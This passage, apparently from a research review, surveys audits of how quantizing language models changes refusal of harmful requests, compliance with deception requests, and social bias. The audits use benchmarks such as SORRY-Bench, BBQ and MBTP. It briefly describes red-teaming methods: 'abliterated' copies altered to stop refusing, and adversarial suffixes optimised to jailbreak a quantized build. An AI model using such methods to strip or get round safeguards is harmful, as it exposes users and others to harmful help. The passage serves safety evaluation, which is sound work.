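| Entropy of the 8-bit answer | 0.682 | 0.767 | 62.3% |
| Probability from the 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 | 63.0% |
| Probability from the 8-bit copy with the options reordered | 0.732 | 0.809 | 66.2% |

Using a second precision added almost nothing. For the smaller model, the difference in AUROC from entropy was 0.001, with an interval from −0.009 to +0.011. The disagreement score and entropy probably measure largely the same uncertainty, as their rank correlation was 0.83. Adding random noise to the weights instead of rounding them gave a signal of about the same quality, so the little information in the signal was not specific to quantization.

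Asking the 8-bit copy again with the options in a different order worked better than running the 6-bit copy, but used about a third more memory traffic. On one measure of disagreement, the badly damaged 3-bit copy was misleading. It answered almost at random, so it disagreed most with the 8-bit copy's confident answers, which were more often right. Khan and T also tried sending the least certain questions to the larger model. At equal total memory traffic, choosing those questions by entropy alone gave better results than either method that needs an extra run.

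## Audits of refusal and harmful compliance in quantized models

A refusal audit compares how often an original model and its quantized versions comply with the same harmful requests. In some published audits of 4-bit versions, the refusal rate hardly changed, but in one, the rate for a small Llama model fell by 68 percentage points.

The earliest audits covered more than refusal. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) compared compressed models on several aspects of trustworthiness. *Silent Alarm* (2026), a paper on how models recognise danger, cites its finding that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. Agnihotri and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that compression affects some areas of safety more than others.

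In *Beyond Perplexity* (2024), Zhichao Xu and colleagues tested 8-bit and 4-bit builds of Llama-2-7B and two Tülu-2 models for toxic and biased text, using rules and a moderation classifier from OpenAI. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, cites them for the argument that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, is a poor guide to safety after compression. Toxicity tests don't show whether a model will refuse to help with a crime, which later audits measure directly.

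### Human ratings of 4-bit and 2-bit builds

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with four quantization methods. AWQ and QUIK round weights individually, and QUIK leaves the most important ones unrounded. QuIP# and AQLM round groups of weights together, which lets them use as few as 2 bits per weight.

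The researchers considered existing prompt sets too easy for modern models. They took questions from one of them, XSafety, and had GPT-4o estimate ten times how likely it was to decline each question. They dropped those with an average below 50% and reviewed the rest by hand, which left 1,067 questions. A judge model, Gemma-2-27B, labelled the replies and agreed with human raters 92% of the time. It rated these shares of replies as safe:

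| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, so a method's good safety result on one model is weak evidence that it will be safe on another. The number of bits also doesn't reliably predict safety, because Llama's 2-bit AQLM build was safer than its 4-bit QuIP# build.

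Five linguists rated the replies of four versions of Llama. They judged 7.4% of replies unsafe for the original model, 7.8% for the QUIK build and 13.5% for the 2-bit QuIP# build. The QuIP# build's share of safe replies was 11.8 points lower than the original's. Unsafe replies accounted for 6.1 points of that drop, and gibberish or repetition for nearly all the rest.

Kharinaev and colleagues also used SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of whether a model picks the safe answer. The original Llama and an "abliterated" copy, altered to stop it refusing, both scored 73.9%. The linguists rated 37% of the altered copy's replies unsafe. A model can therefore keep the same score on a multiple-choice safety test even after it stops refusing many requests.

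### Precision and temperature

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models from six families. They ran 16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ versions of each model at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Raising the temperature makes a model more likely to choose tokens it scores as unlikely, while at 0 it always chooses the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies, 2,000 for each of 161 configurations.

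At 4 bits, seven of the nine models gave harmful replies no more often than at 16 bits. The clearest loss was in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safeguards before quantization and went from 18.5% harmful replies to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard quantization is usually neutral for safety. If quantization were equally likely to raise or lower each model's rate, seven or more of the nine would avoid a rise about 9% of the time, so the count is not evidence of a general benefit. It is evidence against a general loss, but other models could be exceptions, as SmolLM3-3B was.

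*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also found small changes. On English prompts from MultiJail, a set of harmful requests, the rate of safe replies rose by less than one point in the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Gemma-7B and fell by 2.6 points in the AWQ build of Llama-3.1-8B. That drop is smaller than the standard deviation of the original Llama model's results (3.3 points).

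In the same study, 99.8% of Gemma-7B's output was invalid after quantization with SmoothQuant, and its share of unsafe replies fell from 6.9% to zero. An audit that reported only harmful compliance would rank this broken build as the safest.

Prasad and Pal found that temperature was a larger risk than precision. Their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1, even where the average rate of harmful replies changed little. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a similar pattern without quantization. The flip rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at a temperature of 1. Yet compliance across the study's four models was lowest at a temperature of 1, possibly because the replies were less coherent.

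Temperature can also hide or soften the effect of rounding. Suppose that a model either refuses or complies with its first token, and that refusal leads by a margin *m*. At temperature *T*, the probability of compliance is 1/(1 + e^(*m*/*T*)). In this invented example, rounding lowers the margin by 0.5 on two prompts:

| Margin in favour of refusal | Compliance, greedy decoding | Compliance, temperature 1 |
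|---|---|---|
| 1.0 → 0.5 | 0% → 0% | 27% → 38% |
| 0.2 → −0.3 | 0% → 100% | 45% → 57% |

On the first prompt, a greedy test misses a real change. On the second, rounding reverses the greedy decision but changes the sampled rate by only 12 points, because the two outcomes were already almost equally likely. This could help explain why Prasad and Pal also found that quantization and high temperature together usually did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. Their index of the extra harm ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, where a positive value means that the combination did more harm than the sum.

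Other studies differ on whether temperature raises the average rate of harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), which tested models on randomly altered prompts, found that quantization affected safety more than temperature did. Quantizing weights and activations to 8 bits preserved safety, while quantizing weights to 4 bits tended to reduce it (by 10.5% for Llama 3). Sampling rarely reduced it.

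Separating the average compliance rate from the stability of individual decisions makes these results easier to reconcile. Higher temperature reliably makes decisions less stable, but its effect on the average depends on the model. Stability matters because a user can ask again. If a model complies with a request 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent replies complies is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

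### Uneven losses in two small models

The SORRY-Bench results described earlier for Qwen3-4B come from a wider comparison by Agnihotri and colleagues, who gave the original model and three builds of it 300 prompts from each of four sets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the replies.

| What the judge counted, Qwen3-4B | BF16 | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed precise instructions (InFoBench) | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
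| Satisfied ordinary users' requests (WildChat) | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |
| Complied with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Complied with requests to deceive (DeceptionBench) | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |

The INT4 build followed precise instructions almost as well as the original but complied with requests to deceive 11 percentage points more often. The AWQ build's ability to follow precise instructions fell the most, but it complied with fewer harmful requests than the original. Agnihotri and colleagues call this uneven pattern "jagged robustness". They suggest that refusals of requests to deceive weaken more because these prompts are more ambiguous than the severe violations in SORRY-Bench. That would fit the margin model if ambiguous requests have smaller margins.

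With 300 prompts, the evidence for the pattern is limited. In an unpaired test, the rise in deception would be significant before correcting for the 12 comparisons in the table (p is about 0.007), but not after. The rise on SORRY-Bench would not be significant even without the correction. A paired test might give stronger results, but it would need the outcome for each prompt.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seems to lose far more. On 450 SORRY-Bench requests, its measured compliance was 56.7% in BF16, 59.8% in INT8, 60.2% with AWQ and 77.6% in INT4. However, the researchers marked 42% of the INT4 replies as incoherent because they were so repetitive, compared with 3.1% of the BF16 replies. Only 58% of the INT4 replies were coherent, so at least 19.6% must have been incoherent replies that the judge counted as compliant.

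Based on these totals, coherent compliance rose by at most 4.4 points and may have fallen, because it was at least 53.6% in the original (56.7 minus 3.1) and at most 58% in the INT4 build. Repetitive text can still contain harmful information, but most of the measured 20.9-point rise is not clear evidence that the build became more useful to someone seeking help with harm.

The choice of judge also affected the results. In a separate test on 426 SORRY-Bench requests, a judge model trained for that benchmark rated the original Qwen3-4B as complying with 35.9% of requests and the INT4 build with 44.1%, a gap of 8.2 percentage points. The gap was 4.3 points with the DeepSeek judge on its 300 requests. The two tests also used different prompts, so the judge may not explain the whole difference between these gaps.

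Agnihotri and colleagues then optimised an adversarial suffix, a string of text added to a request, to work on the INT4 build and fail on the original. The gap grew to 13.6 points, mainly because the original refused more often. A second judge, which checked only for refusal phrases, measured a gap of 35.5 points, because many of the INT4 replies began as if to comply but contained little harmful content.

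### Retained quality as a stand-in for a safety test

Kadadekar asked whether a developer who has confirmed that a build still writes well can skip the safety test. The audit compares 51 combinations of model and format, using six models from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters. Forty of the combinations are in GGUF format, ranging from 16-bit originals to the nominally 2-bit Q2_K, five are AWQ builds and six are GPTQ builds.

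The quality tests used 735 prompts, including summarization, question-answering and short programming tasks. A main measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer. The safety tests used 468 prompts and covered refusal, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias. The models generated all replies with greedy decoding.

A build counts as a "hidden danger" if quality falls by no more than 2 points from the baseline while refusal falls by at least 10. It counts as a near-hidden danger if quality falls by up to 5 points. Such a build would probably pass a quality check. Kadadekar found nine hidden dangers and one near-hidden danger, with refusal losses of about 11 to 68 points. Seven of the nine hidden dangers were AWQ or GPTQ builds.

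Kadadekar correlated each quality measure with each safety measure across each model's builds. In all 36 pairs, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others, so a developer could not use quality as even a rough indicator of safety.

By contrast, none of the six Q4_K_M builds was a hidden danger, and a judge model found that their refusal rates changed by at most 2.7 points. The audit still rejected one of them, the build of Phi-2. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a self-published report on the same 51 rows that has not been peer reviewed, attributes the rejection to an 11-point shift in truthfulness. That test had 50 questions per build, and the report estimates that the smallest change it could reliably detect was 27.7 points, so the rejection may be due to chance.

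### How much of the loss comes from rounding

The refusal losses in Kadadekar's list come from a detector that looks for about 15 refusal phrases and can miss contractions such as "I can't". Banterhearts also reports refusal rates from a judge model, Gemma 3 12B. For eight of the ten rows, the two measures compare as follows:

| Model and build | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal, phrase detector | Change in refusal, judge |
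|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

By the judge's count, none of the three GGUF builds in the table lost 10 points of refusal, so none would meet the definition, but the five AWQ and GPTQ builds still would. The other two rows are AWQ and GPTQ builds of Mistral-7B, which lost 15.9 and 12.3 points by the phrase detector. That detector is unreliable for Mistral, because it found refusals in only 23.6% of the baseline's replies, compared with 91.3% for the judge. A modest change in how Mistral words its refusals could produce a loss of this size.

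Kadadekar had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies from the safety tests. Its labels matched Gemma's 89.9% of the time and kept all ten rows in the same categories, so the findings are less likely to depend on one judge's quirks. However, the losses measured by the phrase detector in the main list are still larger than those measured by the judge.

The software used to run the models may also explain some of the loss. The baselines and other GGUF models ran in Ollama, a program based on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers, a Hugging Face library. The comparison therefore changed both the software and the quantization method.

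The program used to run a model can affect its safety scores. In Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026), three small models scored 6 to 25 points lower on safety when run from 16-bit weights in vLLM than from quantized files in Ollama. The less safe versions were the unrounded ones, so rounding can't have caused the drop. The report attributes it to differences between the chat templates in GGUF files and those in Hugging Face's files. Scores on knowledge tests varied by only 4 to 8 points, so a knowledge benchmark would have given little sign of the drop in safety.

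The losses of about 22 points for Llama-3.2-3B are within the range that a change of program produced, but the 44-point loss for the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B is outside it. This comparison is only suggestive, because the other program was vLLM instead of Transformers and the automated safety scores agreed poorly with a judge model. Banterhearts also states that all builds received the same prompt templates. Settling the question would require running the 16-bit originals in Transformers on the same harmful prompts.

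The large gains in quality are another reason to suspect a difference in set-up. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, rose by 27.3 points for the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, and it is not obvious how rounding could cause this. Banterhearts attributes the gain to the build writing longer, more fluent text instead of refusing harmful prompts. But the quality tests used ordinary tasks, so this would explain the gain only if the original model was refusing many harmless requests.

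Rounding a model's weights may also undermine the safety of its chat format. Kaya cites a 2026 industry paper by Park, Kim and Lee, *Quantization Breaks the Format*, on this effect in models that run on users' own devices. If this happens, an evaluator should test the build with the exact template that its users will have.

Faulty conversions may also have caused some of the losses. AutoAWQ, the tool that made the AWQ builds, could not convert Phi-2. In Phi-2's GPTQ build, the most common refusal opening changed from an apology to the start of a numbered answer. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost about 13 points of BERTScore, far more than a well-made 4-bit build of a larger model normally loses on benchmarks. Kadadekar made only one build per model and method, with default settings, so some of the losses may be specific to these files.

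Whatever the exact size of these losses, good output quality does not justify skipping the safety test if even a few builds write well but refuse fewer harmful requests. The INT4 build of Qwen3-4B may be an example, since it followed instructions about as well as the original but complied with more requests to deceive.

Quantizing the key-value cache can also make a model refuse less often. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou gave 1,894 prompts to 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Quantizing the cache removed 15.2% of Mistral-7B's refusals but raised its perplexity by only 3%. They found no bit width that was safe for every model. A developer may therefore need to repeat the safety test after changing only a server setting.

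### Internal probes and the refusal-template screen

Measurements inside the model might identify dangerous builds if quality tests can't. Kadadekar tried four such measurements on 17 versions that could run in Hugging Face's software. The two that measured changes in the model's uncertainty about the first token and in its calibration did not distinguish dangerous builds from the rest.

Another probe compared the "refusal direction", the pattern of internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, before and after quantization. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, stayed above 0.97 in every build, including those that refused much less often after quantization.

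The fourth looked at neurons that responded very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization error was 1.39 times as large in these neurons as in others, but this was equally true of the safe and dangerous builds.

Kadadekar had more success with the wording of refusals. An original model usually begins most refusals with the same few words. Builds with lower refusal rates tended to give longer refusals with more varied openings. The refusal-template screen computes a score from four features of the refusals: the share that use the most common opening, the share with a unique opening, how evenly they are spread across openings, and their average length.

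For each build, the screen takes the size of the change in each feature from the baseline and rescales it to run from 0 to 1 across all the builds. It then calculates a weighted sum,

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄,

where *x* is a rescaled change and *w* is larger for features that correlated more strongly with the loss of refusal. A score below 0.10 means low risk. Of the 45 builds other than baselines, 23 had low scores and 22 did not. All ten hidden and near-hidden dangers were among the 22.

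Kadadekar chose the features and the cutoffs on the same builds. Refitting the weights with each build left out in turn gave the same result, but the data still included other builds of the same model, and the features and cutoffs stayed fixed. Ten detections out of ten are also consistent with a true detection rate as low as 72%. Kadadekar therefore presents the screen as a way to decide which builds to test first, and warns users to recalibrate it for other models or software.

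A much simpler rule does almost as well as the screen on these data. Testing every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K build and skipping the rest would select 23 builds, including all ten dangerous ones, without examining any replies. The rule shares the screen's weakness, because an evaluator could choose these formats only after seeing the results. But it suggests that the screen may succeed largely because it separates the formats in this collection.

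The screen also saves less work than it seems to, because an evaluator needs the build's replies to harmful prompts to measure how refusals begin, and a judge model can label those replies directly. In Kadadekar's audit, the second judge labelled 11,470 replies for about $25.

### Why the audits disagree

The main results are hard to compare directly, because the audits differ in almost every part of their design.

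| Audit | Models | Builds | Prompts and judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | 4-bit and 2-bit, four methods | 1,067 difficult questions; Gemma-2-27B and people | Safe replies changed by +0.2 to −8.6 points at 4 bits and −4.0 to −14.7 at 2 bits |
| *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* | Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ, GPTQ and others | MultiJail in English | Safe replies changed by under 3 points with AWQ; one SmoothQuant build was broken |
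| Prasad and Pal | Nine models, six families | 8-bit GPTQ, 4-bit AWQ | About 2,000 replies per configuration; six judge models | No rise in harmful replies for seven models at 4 bits; from 18.5% to 36.0% for SmolLM3-3B |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B | INT8, AWQ, INT4 | 300 or 450 from SORRY-Bench; DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Compliance rose by 4.3 and 20.9 points in INT4, but many replies from the smaller model were incoherent |
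| Kadadekar | Six models, up to 7.6B | GGUF, AWQ, GPTQ | AdvBench and jailbreaks; phrase detector and two judge models | Nine hidden dangers, seven of them AWQ or GPTQ |
| Xu and colleagues | 11 models, 3.8B to 72B | Key-value cache | 1,894 prompts | Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals |

Many of the largest losses occurred in small models, including SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, which all have three billion parameters or fewer. Other factors matter too. Phi-2 is also small and refused less than most other models before quantization, yet its refusal rate, as measured by the phrase detector, fell only from 58.6% at 16 bits to 55.0% in Q2_K. With GPTQ, it fell to 3.2%. There is less evidence on larger models. Kadadekar limits the conclusions to small and mid-sized models, and most of the weight-quantization audits here tested models no larger than about 8 billion parameters.

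The method also matters, but no method has a consistent effect. AWQ left refusal nearly unchanged in Gemma-7B but greatly reduced it in Kadadekar's build of Llama-3.2-1B. Bit width can't fully explain the gap between AWQ and GGUF in Kadadekar's results. According to the judge, Llama-3.2-1B refused 96.4% of harmful prompts in Q3_K_S, a GGUF format with about 3.5 bits per weight, and 62.6% with AWQ, which has about 4. Another possible cause is the calibration text used for the AWQ and GPTQ builds. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that even harmless calibration data could lower safety.

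How far refusal rates can fall depends on the prompts. The judge found that the 16-bit Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B refused every harmful prompt, so their refusal rates could not rise. AdvBench consists of blunt instructions that have been public since 2023, so developers have had time to train their models to refuse them. A quantized model that complies with these instructions has lost refusals that should have been among the most secure. Even a model that refuses them all may still comply with more ambiguous harmful requests.

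Harder prompts do not always increase the measured safety loss. Kharinaev and colleagues ran the same builds on XSafety and on a harder subset they had selected from it. For Mistral's 4-bit QuIP# build, the loss grew from 1.3 points on XSafety to 5.3 on the harder questions. For its QUIK build, the loss hardly changed, at 7.9 and 8.4 points. An evaluator who used only XSafety would have seen the problem with QUIK but largely missed the one with QuIP#.

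## Experiments on bias and open-ended answers

Researchers usually test a language model for social bias by giving it multiple-choice questions, comparing the probabilities it assigns to stereotyped and non-stereotyped sentences, or letting it write freely and having a judge label the text. These methods can give opposite results for the same compressed model.

BBQ is a common multiple-choice test for bias. Its ambiguous questions describe two people from different social groups and ask, for example, which one is bad with technology, without giving enough information to tell. The model can name either person or answer "unknown", which is always correct for these questions. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) argue that recent models score too well on established bias tests for the results to be informative, so they studied stories that 23 models wrote freely.

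### Stereotypes in free text

Emilio Ferrara's *QuantiBias*, first released in July 2026, combines short tests with open-ended ones. The main open-ended test, MBTP, has 320 prompts in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. In one, a user planning workshops in Lisbon and Havana asks whether to enforce a strict schedule. A 1-bit model wrote that the pace of work is often slower and more social by German or Dutch standards. A second open-ended test, CEB, asks the model to continue a biased text.

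Ferrara tested Qwen3.6-27B at several precisions, along with Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model that its developers trained from Qwen3.6-27B. One judge was Qwen3-8B, from the same family as the models under test, and the other was Claude Sonnet 5, which is independent of them. The July version gives these results, as percentages:

| Test | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits (Bonsai) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
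| Refused harmful requests | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Refused harmless requests | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| Chose "unknown" on ambiguous BBQ questions | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Endorsed a stereotype on MBTP, Qwen judge | not measured | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| Endorsed a stereotype on MBTP, independent judge | not measured | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Biased continuation on CEB, Qwen judge | not measured | 3.5 | 21.9 | 24.9 |
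| Biased continuation on CEB, independent judge | not measured | 13.5 | 23.0 | 37.6 |

Scores on the short tests barely change, while the independent judge finds a stereotype in about a quarter of the MBTP answers. Without a full-precision rate, it is unclear how much of that quarter comes from quantization, because the original model may endorse stereotypes just as often. In a smaller check on five other model families, neither judge found a clear difference between 8-bit and 2-bit builds. If the 8-bit builds behaved like their originals, most of the stereotypes in that check were there before compression.

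The July abstract nevertheless describes quantized models as "measurably more biased", while calling a further rise with compression less certain. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026), an article for a policy audience, also treats the further rise as less certain and notes that the trend depends on the judge. The Qwen judge's MBTP rate nearly doubles between 5.2 and 1.1 bits, but the independent judge's rises by less than three points. The Qwen judge is the less trustworthy of the two. In a separate comparison of three judges, its labels were uncorrelated with those of either of the others, which came from outside the Qwen family and agreed fairly well with each other (0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

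*QuantiBias* also lists 48 prompts on which the Qwen judge labelled all six replies neutral at 5.2 bits but at least one as an endorsement at 1.1 bits. Chance alone could produce a list this long. If every reply to every prompt had a 4.2% chance of being an endorsement at both precisions, the probability of six neutral replies followed by at least one endorsement in the next six would be 0.77 × 0.23, or about 18%, which is about 56 of the 320 prompts. An independent judge also found no stereotype in 10 of the 48 examples.

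A later version of the abstract adds a comparison with full precision. It covers eight precision levels of Qwen3.6-27B, six of Gemma-4-31B, and Bonsai-27B, and measures how often a model rebuts a stereotype by challenging it, correcting it or declining to go along with it. Down to 4.0 bits per weight, this rate stayed within 5 points of the full-precision model's. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points in every build, while refusal and multiple-choice results changed by only 3 to 8 points. The form of the test therefore mattered much more below 3 bits than at 4 bits and above.

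A model that rebuts stereotypes less often does not always endorse them more often. Qwen's lowest-precision builds mostly stopped writing answers and repeated the prompt instead. This may explain part of the July rise on CEB, because a judge could mistake a repeated stereotype for an endorsement. Gemma at 2.2 bits and Bonsai kept writing answers, and their endorsement rates rose by 17 and 20 points. On MBTP, Bonsai's endorsement rate hardly changed, because it did not assert the stereotype itself when it complied with loaded requests that the original model would have challenged.

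Ferrara explains the gap between the two forms of test with the margin model. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests and to choose unbiased options, so these decisions have wide margins. They seldom train models not to introduce stereotypes in long answers, so those margins may be narrower. This explanation is plausible, but the July experiments did not measure the margins. In those experiments, letting Qwen reason before answering roughly halved its rate of stereotype endorsement, as scored by the Qwen judge. Reasoning made no difference for Gemma at 4 bits, where 18 of 480 answers endorsed a stereotype with or without it.

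### One build, different bias results

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, compared several types of bias test on the same builds. They used four models with 8 or 14 billion parameters and seven quantization settings. Their results for AWQ builds of Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Test | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for stereotyped sentences, RedditBias (50 = no preference) | 73.4 | 73.3 | 72.9 | 66.7 |
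| Bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions (0 = no bias) | 3.8 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Toxic text, BOLD | 88.9 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 52.4 |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 63.1 | 62.0 | 64.8 | 42.6 |

The 3-bit build is less biased or less offensive than the original on the first and third measures, but much more biased on the second. It also lost 20.5 points on general knowledge, which helps explain the apparent improvements.

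RedditBias compares the probabilities of paired sentences, one stereotyped and one not. A model that ranked each pair at random would score 50, the best possible result. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization lowered the probability of both kinds of sentence, and concluded that the models had become more uncertain rather than less biased. The toxicity test prompted the models to write toxic text about particular groups, so a model can score better by following instructions less well. Shorter replies did not explain the fall in toxicity, but more aggressive quantization tended to reduce the share of replies that a judge rated useful.

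A 2023 study by Gonçalves and Strubell, cited in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026), also found lower bias scores after quantization in the older models BERT and RoBERTa. Marcuzzi and colleagues note that this study relied on probabilities and internal representations, which are less reliable indicators of bias than generated text.

A quantized model may also get a lower score because it answers less often. Suppose the original model gives 200 biased replies to 1,000 prompts, and quantization turns a random 300 of its replies into unusable text. The quantized model then gives about 140 biased replies, so its bias rate falls from 20% to about 14% of all prompts but stays at about 20% of usable replies. In experiments by Marcuzzi and colleagues, quantization did increase the share of prompts without a usable answer. But they removed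 empty replies and refusals before scoring, so the missing answers can't directly explain their lower toxicity scores.

Their 8-bit builds show how unstable some of the tests are. On BBQ, Llama's bias score rose from 3.8 to 5.9 in the 8-bit GPTQ build and to 6.3 in the 4-bit one, so most of the increase at 4 bits was already present at 8 bits. On a fairness test with only 200 prompts, the gap between Llama's favourable decisions for men and for women was 6.1 points in the original, 0.6 in the 8-bit AWQ build, 13.8 in the 8-bit GPTQ build and below 0.5 in both 4-bit builds. Comparing only the original and the 4-bit builds would have suggested that quantization had almost removed the bias.

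### New stereotypes in multiple-choice answers

Quantization can make small models less likely to choose "unknown" when a question can't be answered. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) gave 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions to three models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters, asking each question five times at temperature 0.3. They counted a question as newly biased if the original model never chose the stereotyped answer in its five attempts and the quantized version chose it at least once.

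| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

The percentages are shares of the questions on which the original model had shown no bias. The abstract reports that at 4 bits the models became biased on 2.5 to 5.6% of these questions, while perplexity rose by less than 3% in all three models. But in the paper's tables, the range starts at 2.2%, and only Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by less than 3%.

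This count includes only changes towards bias, so some newly biased questions could reflect chance variation between runs. Rath and Maliakkal did not report a second run of the original models. The closest substitute is the 8-bit build, in which under 1% of questions became biased. That figure may understate the variation, because every build used the same five random seeds as its original, and the same seeds mostly produce the same answers when the probabilities barely change. However, the originals either always or never chose the stereotype on nearly every question, which leaves little room for sampling noise. The 3-bit effect is therefore too large to be chance variation, and most of the 4-bit effect is probably real too.

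At 3 bits, the average share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, and the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. Rath and Maliakkal interpret this as a return to stereotypes that the models learned in pretraining. But the share of remaining answers, which name the other person, must have risen from about 6.1% to 12.7%, so the 13.3-point drop in "unknown" answers was split almost equally between the stereotyped and the other answer. Among answers that named a person, the stereotyped share fell from about 74% to 66%. Users would still receive more stereotyped answers, but this seems to be because the builds guess more often, not because they favour the stereotype more when they guess.

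Multiple-choice tests can therefore sometimes detect the effects of quantization. BBQ showed little change in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model even below 3 bits, but large changes in these smaller models at 3 bits.

### Groups whose changes cancel

Hua and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They used 13 bias tests on ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and on one 8-bit and four 4-bit builds of each. Only 11.4% of the average bias scores changed significantly after correction for multiple tests, and those that did were about as likely to improve as to worsen. Where the average did not change significantly, 13 to 14% of answers still flipped on BBQ and on a test of word associations. The 21% figure reported earlier comes from a test of multi-turn conversations.

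As with accuracy, the original model's uncertainty predicted which answers would flip. On most tests, under 2% of its confident answers changed, compared with 10 to 20% of its uncertain ones. Some flips in the open-ended tests may be labelling errors, because on some of those tests the safety classifier that labelled the answers was correct about only 40 to 55% of the changes it flagged.

The 8-bit builds changed the average score significantly in about 2% of cases, compared with 9 to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Rounding to 4 bits also changed the models' ranking on the conversation test, moving Qwen2.5-3B from fifth least biased to least biased.

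An average can also hide opposite changes for different groups. In BBQ questions about short people, the quantized builds of Qwen2.5-14B gave biased answers 10.3 points less often than the original. In questions about men, they did so 7 points more often. The following invented example uses changes of about this size:

| Questions about | Number | Biased, original | Biased, build | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
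| Short people | 700 | 210 (30%) | 140 (20%) | −10 points |
| Men | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 370 (37%) | +7 points |
| Both groups | 1,700 | 510 (30%) | 510 (30%) | 0 |

The build gives 70 fewer biased answers about short people and 70 more about men, so its average bias is the same as the original model's. Someone who used the build mainly for questions about men would see more bias than with the original.

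Across all models, the changes for these two groups were much smaller, at −1.1 and +1.6 points. The most extreme results, −14.1 points for short people and +18.6 for men, came from builds of two different models, although the paper describes this range as occurring within a single model. Chance has probably exaggerated these results, since they are the largest changes among many builds and groups.

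Marcuzzi and colleagues found less inequality between groups. When toxicity fell, it fell by similar amounts for different groups, and the accuracy gap between sentences about men and about women usually changed by less than 3 points. The exceptions were BBQ, where bias rose most for religion and sometimes gender, and tests in which a model made a decision about a person. They examined only gender, race and religion, so they could not have detected the change for short people.

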